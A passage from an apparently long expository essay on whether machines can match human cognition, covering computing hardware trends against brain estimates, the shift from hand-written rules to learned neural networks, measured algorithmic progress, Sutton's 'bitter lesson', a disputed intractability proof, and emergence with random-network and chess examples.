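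This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks some current even when switched off, and designing it for a lower voltage makes the leak much worse. If the voltage stays the same, halving the dimensions and doubling the speed leaves each transistor's power unchanged, so four times as many transistors give off four times as much heat. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates the end of Dennard's rule to 2005, when cooling began to dominate the cost and performance of processors. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) dates it to 2006, when clock speeds began to level off. Clock speeds have risen little since. The typical computer in Nordhaus's data for 2000 to 2006 ran at 1.8 billion steps a second, and an H100 runs at just under 2 billion.

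Chips continued to gain transistors, and *Kernelization of Discrete Optimization Problems on Parallel Architectures* (2022) describes how designers could use the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), a paper about climate models, calls the result "slower arithmetic, but more of it". An H100 GPU does about half a million operations per clock cycle. Neural networks suit such chips well because the multiplications within a layer can run at the same time, while a long series of steps that each depend on the previous one gains much less.

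### From chips to data centres

The next step was to connect many parallel chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Summit, the leading machine of 2019, had 27,648 AI chips. Colossus had 200,000 in March 2025 and was more than 50 times as fast. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

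The biggest sites have recently grown even faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* listed Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known site, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or twice as much with 8-bit numbers. A site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw more power, at 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2.

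Training runs have grown faster than the hardware. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train leading language models has increased about five times a year since 2020. Companies achieved this by using more and better chips and running them for longer. The largest known run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations.

### Which brain estimates machines have passed

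The table shows when a single machine or site first passed each estimate. The entries from 2002 to 2018 use speeds measured with 64-bit numbers, and the later ones use 16-bit numbers, which are easier to compute with.

| FLOP/s | Estimate of the brain | First passed by |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | Earth Simulator, Japan, 2002 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, scaled by size | Blue Gene/L, US, 2005 |
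| 10^15 | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | Roadrunner, US, 2008 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | Summit, US, 2018 |
| 10^21 | Less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more, according to Carlsmith | Colossus 2, US, 2026 |
| 10^22 | Electrical activity inside each neuron | No single site yet |
| 10^25 | The cells' chemistry as well | Nothing yet |

If 16-bit operations count, Summit also passed 10^18, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a network of neurons that send pulses. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the combined capacity of the world's AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The chips could not have run one simulation together, though, because they are in different places and have different owners.

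If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match a human brain, a single H100, released in 2022, is fast enough. At the top of his range, it would take 100 of them. Hardware speed therefore supports premise 3, unless brain function depends on fine electrical or chemical detail.

A machine that learns from scratch also needs enough computation for its training. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 operations in 30 years, and Grok 4's training used about 500 times as many. Even if the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the training used about five times as many operations as a brain does in 30 years. A shortage of operations is therefore a poor explanation for any human ability that such a model lacks.

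### Memory, data movement and energy

According to *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024), the parts of a chip that calculate have improved much faster than memory and the connections between them.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, thought that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out per second. His estimates for the brain had the same ratio. He put its speed at 10^14 instructions per second and its memory at 100 terabytes, taking each of its 10^14 synapses to store about one byte. The ratio no longer holds for an H100, which is about ten times faster than his estimate for the brain but has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Matching his estimates would take a tenth of an H100 for speed but 1,250 H100s for memory.

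Moving data is also slow. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory, or roughly 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers. In the time it takes to fetch one number, the chip could do about 600 operations. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip does only two operations per token with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so it runs at about one three-hundredth of its full speed. Companies reduce this problem by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each parameter for many users every time it fetches it. Brains have less need to reuse fetched data in this way, since a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it.

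The best-known comparison concerns energy. The power capacity that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives for Colossus 2 could run 47 million brains at 20 watts each. But the data center does not use all this power to run one artificial mind. It can train new models while thousands of copies of older ones answer questions, and it may not always draw its full power.

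Operations per watt is a fairer comparison. Colossus does about 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it is about 75 times more efficient. At 10^17 it would be about 7,500 times more efficient, and at 10^13 the two would be roughly equal. The size of the efficiency gap therefore depends on how much computing the brain does, which is not known. Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 each year. At that rate, closing a 75-fold gap would take about 15 years.

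### Forecasts based on hardware

By about 2000, as Turing had predicted, computers had the 10^9 bits of storage he thought a machine would need for the imitation game. In Nordhaus's data, the typical computer had 5 × 10^8 bits of fast memory in the 1990s and 1.6 × 10^10 after 2000. But no program of the time could play the game nearly as well as Turing expected.

Moravec predicted in 1998 that home computers costing about $1,000 would reach his estimate for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second, before 2030. He was nearly right. In 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card that did roughly 10^14 operations a second and had a list price of $2,000, about the same as $1,000 in 1998 after inflation. But it had only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of what he thought the brain had. He also wrongly expected the speed to come from new components based on quantum effects.

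Hans Moravec based his forecast of AI's abilities on the claim that AI improves as fast as researchers get access to better hardware. He argued that AI had disappointed people because most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran on machines capable of only about a million instructions a second, roughly the power of an insect's brain. He compared human abilities to a landscape that was slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, the foothills of chess and theorem proving were next, and the peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, would be submerged within about fifty years, by around 2048. It is therefore too early to judge the whole forecast.

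A later chess program weakened one of Moravec's pieces of evidence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec attributed to a brain, and he thought this supported his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but in 2009 a program on a mobile phone played at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 a second. The amount of hardware an ability needs depends heavily on the program, so using a graph of computing speed to predict when computers will have that ability is risky.

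The inventor Ray Kurzweil has written two books about a technological "singularity", a period of extremely rapid progress driven by machines that improve themselves. In the first, published in 2005, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second by about 2020. This was too optimistic, as graphics cards at around that price were roughly a hundred times slower. He separately predicted that a machine would pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029, which sensibly allowed time for the software to be developed. That prediction may still prove right, but he expected much of the software to come from studying the brain in detail and did not foresee that language models would learn mainly from text.

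### What could stop the growth

Transistors cannot shrink forever. At the "5-nanometre" stage of manufacturing they are about 30 atoms across, according to *Climbing down Charney's ladder*. Engineers have got round some supposed limits before, as Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. In the mid-1970s, according to Moravec, experienced engineers warned that chips would soon stop improving, just before progress sped up. But shrinking transistors no longer automatically makes them faster, as it did under Dennard's rule, so these past successes are weaker evidence of future progress than they seem.

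Electricity supply may limit this growth first. Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if the trends they found continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought companies could probably obtain the chips and the money, but that power would be the main constraint. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks would have about 2.3 gigawatts when complete in 2028. Splitting a training run between several sites would ease this constraint.

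Money looks like a harder limit if spending has to keep rising at its recent pace. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, while spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Five more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would bring that to almost $100 trillion, not far short of the world's annual economic output. Spending growth must therefore slow, probably well before then. Even if spending stayed flat, improvements in computing per dollar would increase the amount of computing bought each year tenfold about every six years.

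There are some signs of slower growth. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown only about 2.5-fold a year. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that training runs for leading models will reach this length around 2027.

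A slowdown would make little difference to premise 3 if matching the brain takes only 10^15 or even 10^17 FLOP/s, but a great deal if a machine had to reproduce the chemistry of every cell. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continued from Colossus in 2025, a single machine would reach 10^25 FLOP/s in about 2037. It would need around 1,000 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

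## How the right arrangement is found: software from written rules to learning

Premise 4 is that people can find an arrangement of components that produces human abilities. On a modern computer the arrangement is mostly software, because the same hardware can run any program that fits in its memory. Programmers can write all of that software themselves or write a shorter program that learns the rest, and Turing considered both approaches in 1950.

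### Turing's child machine

Turing's estimate that sixty programmers might finish the job in fifty years assumed that they would know what to write. Elsewhere in his paper, he agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver who knows to stop at a red light and go at a green one may meet a faulty light that shows both. Stopping seems safest, but it may cause another problem later. Some people argued from this that humans cannot be machines. Turing thought they were confusing rules that a person consciously follows with laws of nature that govern the body. A person can obey laws of nature without having a complete set of rules to follow, so a suitable arrangement might exist even if nobody could write it down as rules.

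Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and teach it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program. He didn't expect to get it right the first time, so an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This resembles evolution, but Turing hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

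Turing suggested building the machine so that a punishment made its recent actions less likely and a reward made them more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success. He also saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He therefore wanted the teacher to have another way to communicate, such as a simple language for giving orders.

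Turing left open how much to build into the child machine at the start. It might be as simple as possible, or it might begin with a complete system of logic. Researchers still disagree about this.

### Writing the knowledge by hand

Most early AI researchers wrote their programs' knowledge by hand, as symbols and rules. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If it couldn't yet take that action, it set a smaller goal of making that action possible.

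In 1957, Simon claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind (quoted in van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). But the General Problem Solver worked only on puzzles that a person had translated into a short list of objects and permitted actions.

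In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to make up for this by giving programs more knowledge about narrower subjects. They interviewed specialists and turned the answers into rules for programs they called expert systems. MYCIN, from Stanford University, used about 500 rules to identify blood infections and recommend drugs. One rule was roughly that if a bacterium is round, takes up a certain stain and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus. In a blind test published in 1979, specialists judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis acceptable. The Stanford specialists who treated the same cases on paper scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent.

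Expert systems were brittle: they failed abruptly in situations their designers had not foreseen. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would treat cholera with only two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration first. MYCIN had no rule about dehydration because it contained no general knowledge of what patients are or why doctors treat them.

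Rules also took a lot of work to maintain. The computer maker DEC used an expert system, XCON, to choose the parts for each customer's order. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and engineers had to change roughly half of them every year.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked. By the time he died in 2023, it had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of statements. Turing's sixty programmers would have put in 3,000 person-years, so Cyc was fairly close to the experiment he described. It found some commercial uses but never approached the general ability of a person. This doesn't prove that the method can't work, since a different team might have chosen better rules. But one reason to expect trouble is that people can recognise a friend's face without knowing how, so they can't tell a programmer which rules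 to write.

### Learning from errors

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used learning instead in his 1958 perceptron, a network with one adjustable stage, of the kind Minsky and Papert later analysed. It starts with arbitrary weights and changes them only when it makes a mistake. If it should have fired and didn't, the learning rule raises the weight of every input that was on. If it fired when it shouldn't have, the rule lowers those weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights sorts all the training examples correctly, this procedure will find one after a finite number of mistakes.

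A second adjustable stage lets a network compute more but makes learning harder, because the training examples give the right output but not what each unit in the middle should have done. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the error. Several people discovered it independently, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

A network with two parameters is enough to show how it works. A hidden neuron multiplies the input by *a* and passes on the result, or 0 if the result is negative. An output neuron multiplies what it receives by *b*. Suppose the input and the correct output are both 2, and the parameters start at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.

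1. Run the network. The hidden neuron gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output neuron gives 1 × 1 = 1. The output is 1 too low, so the squared error is 1.
2. Find how the squared error changes with the output. The slope is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, so a small increase in the output reduces the error by about twice that amount.
3. Find the slope for *b*. The output changes by 1 for each unit of *b*, because the hidden neuron's value is 1. The slope is −2 × 1 = −2.
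4. Go back one layer to find the slope for *a*. A change in *a* changes the hidden value by twice as much, because the input is 2, and *b* then multiplies that change by 1. The slope is −2 × 1 × 2 = −4.
5. Move each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, *a* rises by 0.2 and *b* by 0.1.

Repeating these steps soon brings the output close to 2:

| | *a* | *b* | Output | Squared error |
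|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| After two steps | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 0.02 |

Large networks learn in the same way, from many examples at once. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs. Finding each slope separately, by changing one parameter slightly and running the network again, would take a billion extra runs per step for a network with a billion parameters. Training can settle on poor parameters that no small step improves, but in practice large networks usually end up with good ones, for reasons that researchers only partly understand.

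For 25 years after 1986, neural networks were one method among many. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each entry was allowed five guesses per photograph. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best team. The network had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in about six days, on two graphics cards made for video games.

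In early 2017 the best language networks read text one token at a time, so a computer couldn't process a long passage all at once. That year researchers at Google introduced the transformer, whose attention step handles every position in parallel. This design suited chips that do many operations at the same time.

These successes surprised many philosophers and psychologists. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes a philosopher who argued in 2002 that such networks were mostly limited to recognising patterns and couldn't, for principled reasons, explain structured thought. Rothschild thinks popular accounts of what changed give too much credit to faster hardware and bigger datasets. Researchers also had to find ways to recast very different problems so that the data could supply a correction for every attempt. Language was an easy case once somebody saw it, because the text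 already contains the correct answer to "what comes next?"

This also eases Turing's worry about how little a pupil learns from rewards. A reward or punishment carries at most one bit. If a model chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, the correct token can carry about 17 bits, and a long text provides one at every position. But Rothschild notes that today's systems still train on vastly more data than any person encounters, with learning methods that nobody has found in a brain.

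### Measuring progress in software

Better software can do the same work with less computation, sometimes far less. A standard example is linear programming, which finds the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. Robert Bixby, who developed some of the leading linear programming software, compared programs from 1988 with programs from 2004. Better algorithms had made them about 3,300 times faster, and better machines had made them another 1,600 times faster. Together, these gains cut a two-month calculation to about a second.

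Linear programming is not typical. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms in 2021 and found that about half had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enormously. For moderately large problems, 30 to 43 per cent of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, describes an earlier study in which Katja Grace compared fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, but considered this optimistic because people tend to measure fields that are improving quickly.

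A better algorithm often gives a larger speedup on a bigger problem. A simple way of sorting *n* names takes about *n*² steps, while a good one takes about *n* log₂ *n*. The good method is about 100 times faster for 1,000 names and about 50,000 times faster for a million. How much sorting algorithms have improved therefore depends on the length of the list.

AI researchers usually measure how much less computation a newer method needs to train a model to the same performance. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *GATE* (2025), a study that models the economics of automation, cites research from the same year estimating that the computation needed halves roughly every eight months.

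Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, soon become too easy for new models, so a single benchmark rarely covers many years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 of them. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and that a model should score 50 per cent when the two are equal. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the researchers could calculate the abilities of 179 models and the difficulties of the benchmarks on one scale.

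To separate the effect of better methods from that of extra computation, they looked at families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each family used the same training methods but different amounts of computation. On average, ten times as much computation raised ability by about 0.39 units. Better methods raised the ability of leading models by about 0.30 units a year at a fixed amount of computation. A year of better methods therefore raised ability as much as using about six times as much computation (10^(0.30/0.39)).

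This figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama families gave estimates of five and four times a year, but the Llama 3.1 family gave 20. Extra computation had helped the Llama 3.1 models less, which left more of the general improvement to be explained by better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why this family was different. With only four models in each family, the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

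### Why some gains appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold improvement. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the changes increased the computation needed less than twofold, and all of them together increased it less than tenfold. Even after including other inventions from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale.

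Most of the missing improvement seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the amounts of computation in use in 2017, the factor was about 77.

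The advantage grows because the two networks improve at different rates. Suppose that the avoidable part of a network's error falls in proportion to C^(−p), where C is the training computation. If p is 0.10 for the LSTM and 0.12 for the transformer, the LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.12/0.10), or C^1.2, to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's advantage is therefore proportional to C^0.2. Raising C by a factor of 100,000 makes that advantage ten times larger, although nobody has invented anything new. (These values of p are only for illustration.)

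Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement at the amount of training computation typical of notable models in 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the improvement the researchers could explain. But they trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so the large factors are extrapolated far beyond the scale they tested.

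Measured progress in algorithms also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. If all laboratories had stopped inventing new methods in 2017 but kept buying more computation, their transformers would still have pulled further ahead of LSTMs each year. Researchers would then find rapid algorithmic progress if they compared new models with LSTMs, but none if they compared them with the transformers of 2017.

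This is one reason the estimates conflict. Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, and acknowledged that they lacked the data to check this. The studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well networks predict text, whereas benchmark scores also benefit from later training, including training models to reason at length.

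*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula that shows how the benefit of finding a better arrangement could depend on the available hardware. In the extreme case it describes, capability equals training computation (T) multiplied by either T or the quality of the available algorithms (A), whichever is smaller. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and improving A to 1,000 changes nothing. If T is 1,000, the same improvement raises capability from 100,000 to a million.

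The same paper suggests another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their growing budgets led them to look for such methods. If so, researchers with fixed budgets might find methods that help small models just as much. The evidence so far cannot separate the two explanations, because the field has never gone long without more computation.

### The bitter lesson

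Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, drew a general conclusion from this history in a short essay of 2019, "The Bitter Lesson". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting much cheaper.
2. Building human knowledge of a subject into a program helps at first, but it makes the program complicated and eventually holds it back.
3. Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as computation grows.
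4. In the long run, search and learning will therefore beat programs built on human knowledge.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He thought researchers in each field had spent years encoding human knowledge in their programs, and that simpler methods using more computation had then outperformed those programs. The lesson was bitter because the researchers had wanted their own understanding to matter. He concluded that they should build only the means of discovering knowledge into their programs.

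Sutton's examples don't fully support his argument. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, relied on massive search, but it judged positions using about 8,000 features that its makers had designed with advice from a grandmaster. The ImageNet network of 2012 also had knowledge of pictures built in. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, so once it learns to spot an ear in one corner, it can spot one anywhere. Four successful fields are also a small sample, and Sutton chose them after seeing the results.

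A more general objection is that no learner can work without assumptions. If a sequence begins 0, 1, 0, 1, a learner that predicts the pattern will continue does no better than guessing when its results are averaged over every possible continuation. This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorems. Even a general method like the transformer has designed structure, which happens to suit a wide range of data.

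Sutton can accept this and still argue that built-in knowledge should shrink as computation grows. Research on computer vision gives him some support. In 2020, researchers at Google trained transformers, which have much less built-in structure than convolutional networks, on pictures. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge was a substitute for data, and became less useful once there was enough data.

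Evidence from other fields so far favours keeping specialised designs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace such designs for data such as graphs, proteins and tables. In one experiment, rewording the description of a graph changed a model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. In another, researchers removed the language model from three forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry all tried using text alone, then put specialised parts back. Rezaee concludes that designers have moved the specialised structure elsewhere rather than eliminated it. He selected the papers alone, and many of them tested models that newer ones have since outperformed. Sutton would probably expect more computation to make these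 specialised parts unnecessary too, which future experiments can test.

*Where Cognition Lives* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learned to solve puzzles and to decide when to stop working, but never learned to spend more effort on puzzles worth more points. A short hand-written rule did this easily. The networks had only 4 to 6 million parameters, and the researchers assigned the points at random, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

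For premise 4, the disagreement is about how much people still have to discover themselves. If Sutton is right, they need a good learning method and a lot of computation and data, but if his critics are right, they also need to find the right built-in structure, perhaps a different one for each kind of ability.

### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

Van Rooij and colleagues think no amount of either kind of progress will be enough in practice. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they don't dispute that a suitable program exists. They claim to have proved that nobody can find it by learning from data, because the time required grows too fast.

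They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a supply of examples. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of *n* binary digits, with something a human might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that responds to new situations in a human-like way. To make the proof stronger, van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier than a real engineer's:

- She can draw as many unbiased examples as her time allows.
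- The examples contain no errors or irrelevant material.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- She doesn't have to succeed every time, and her program only has to do slightly better than chance.
- A program that meets this standard definitely exists.

The proof connects her task to a problem that theorists already believe is intractable. In that problem, a source produces strings of digits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. One could give it examples from the source, have it produce several programs, and test them on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. This would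 solve the intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her method cannot exist.

They infer that any human-like AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only because people haven't tested it thoroughly. They argue that building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, because an efficient way to make and join the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole.

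*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof requires a learning method to work on every source of examples that a computer could efficiently generate, including sources that scramble their labels as a secret code would. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is far from arbitrary. For example, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, and natural images have much regular structure. The proof therefore shows that no method can efficiently learn everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s, but leaves open whether some method can learn human behaviour.

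Guerzhoy supports this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs". Every step applies equally well, yet networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One might reply that human behaviour includes cases as hard to learn as a secret code, since people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that the data could also include the written working, which might make the procedure much easier to learn. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary procedures or only the fairly small number they have been taught. He thinks a repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no learner's built-in assumptions suit it. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour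 is feasible.

The generous conditions make the task easier in several ways, but requiring success on every source makes it harder in another, so the result does not set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. The theorem also concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and gives no level of complexity at which learning must fail. Even a valid proof of this kind might not rule out learning to handle everyday human situations.

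In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) points out that evolution, a physical process on Earth, produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable, either an astronomically unlikely event happened here or theorists are wrong about which problems are intractable. This doesn't show that Dr. Ingenia's approach will work, because evolution didn't learn from a file of recorded human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, and engineers would need a much quicker search.

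## Whether more of the same produces new abilities

Engineers could avoid much of that search if they could simply scale up a design that already works a little. That depends on whether adding more of the same components can give a machine new abilities or only improves the ones it has.

### Degree, kind and emergence

Two things differ in degree when one has more of some property than the other, as when one car is faster than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as when one vehicle can fly and the other can't. A change in degree can cause a change in kind. For example, an aeroplane on a runway only gains speed, but at a certain speed it takes off.

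Emergence, in its simplest sense, means that a whole has a property its parts lack. Philosophers distinguish a weak form from a strong one. According to Mark Bedau's 1997 definition, a property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their arrangement, but the only way to work it out is to simulate the system step by step. One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One pattern of five squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, which people found out by running it.

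David Chalmers (2006) calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. Everything a digital computer does follows from its program and inputs, so its behaviour can be only weakly emergent. Any strongly emergent human ability would therefore be a problem for premise 2. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and the argument about cognition sets consciousness aside.

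Many AI researchers use "emergent" in yet another sense, only for abilities that appear suddenly or unpredictably as models grow. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition ignores what happens inside the model. If companies had built only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would not have seemed emergent.

### Anderson's "More Is Different"

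The physicist Philip Anderson wrote the best-known essay on this subject in 1972. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic physical laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large and complicated things behave. He wrote that psychology is not applied biology, nor biology applied chemistry, because new properties appear at each level of size and complexity and scientists need new concepts to describe them.

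One of his examples is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms, and it flips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second. Phosphine has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and flips about a tenth as often. Nobody had observed any flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule, which is much larger, stays left-handed or right-handed indefinitely, although the laws governing its atoms treat left and right alike.

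The flipping rate falls gradually as the molecules get heavier, until a flip takes longer than anyone could wait. At that point a chemist has to treat handedness as a fixed property of the molecule. Anderson's example shows how a difference in quantity can in practice become a difference in kind without any new law.

### A network with a threshold

In some systems the change is much sharper. Around 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied what happens when someone takes a large number of dots and links pairs of them at random. They asked how large the biggest connected cluster would be. With a million dots, the answer depends on the average number of links per dot:

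| Average links per dot | Dots in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | a few dozen |
| 0.9 | a few hundred |
| 1.1 | about 176,000 |
| 1.5 | about 583,000 |
| 2 | about 797,000 |

Going from 0.9 to 1.1 takes only 100,000 more links of the same kind as the first 450,000. The threshold is at one because a trail of links followed outwards from any dot soon dies out if each dot leads on average to fewer than one new dot. If each leads to more than one, the trail can keep growing until it reaches a sizeable share of all the dots. Turing's atomic pile has a critical size for the same reason, with neutrons in place of links.

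A short formula gives the size of the giant cluster. Let c be the average number of links per dot and S the share of all dots that belong to the cluster. A dot has on average cS links into the cluster, and the chance that it has none is e^(−cS), so

S = 1 − e^(−cS).

When c is one or less, the only solution is S = 0. When c is 2, S is about 0.80.

Random networks show that adding more of the same can produce something new, but they don't show that thinking works this way. Many things have no threshold. Doubling an amount of sand, for example, only doubles its weight. Mathematicians can derive the threshold for random networks from the way the links are placed, but nobody has derived one for reasoning, or even identified which quantity would have to cross it.

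### Chess as a measured case

Chess is useful here because, for more than sixty years, people have measured both how well programs play and how much computation they use. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the programs' computing power rose by a factor of about 10^8. On average, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, so each further gain of that size took ten times as much computing power as the last. The figure for Go was nearly the same, at 246 points. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase improved three-day forecasts by a third of a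 degree.

The way chess programs search helps to explain this. A program looks ahead through the possible moves, the replies to each of them, and so on. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, the program would have to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Each extra move would take ten times as much computation.

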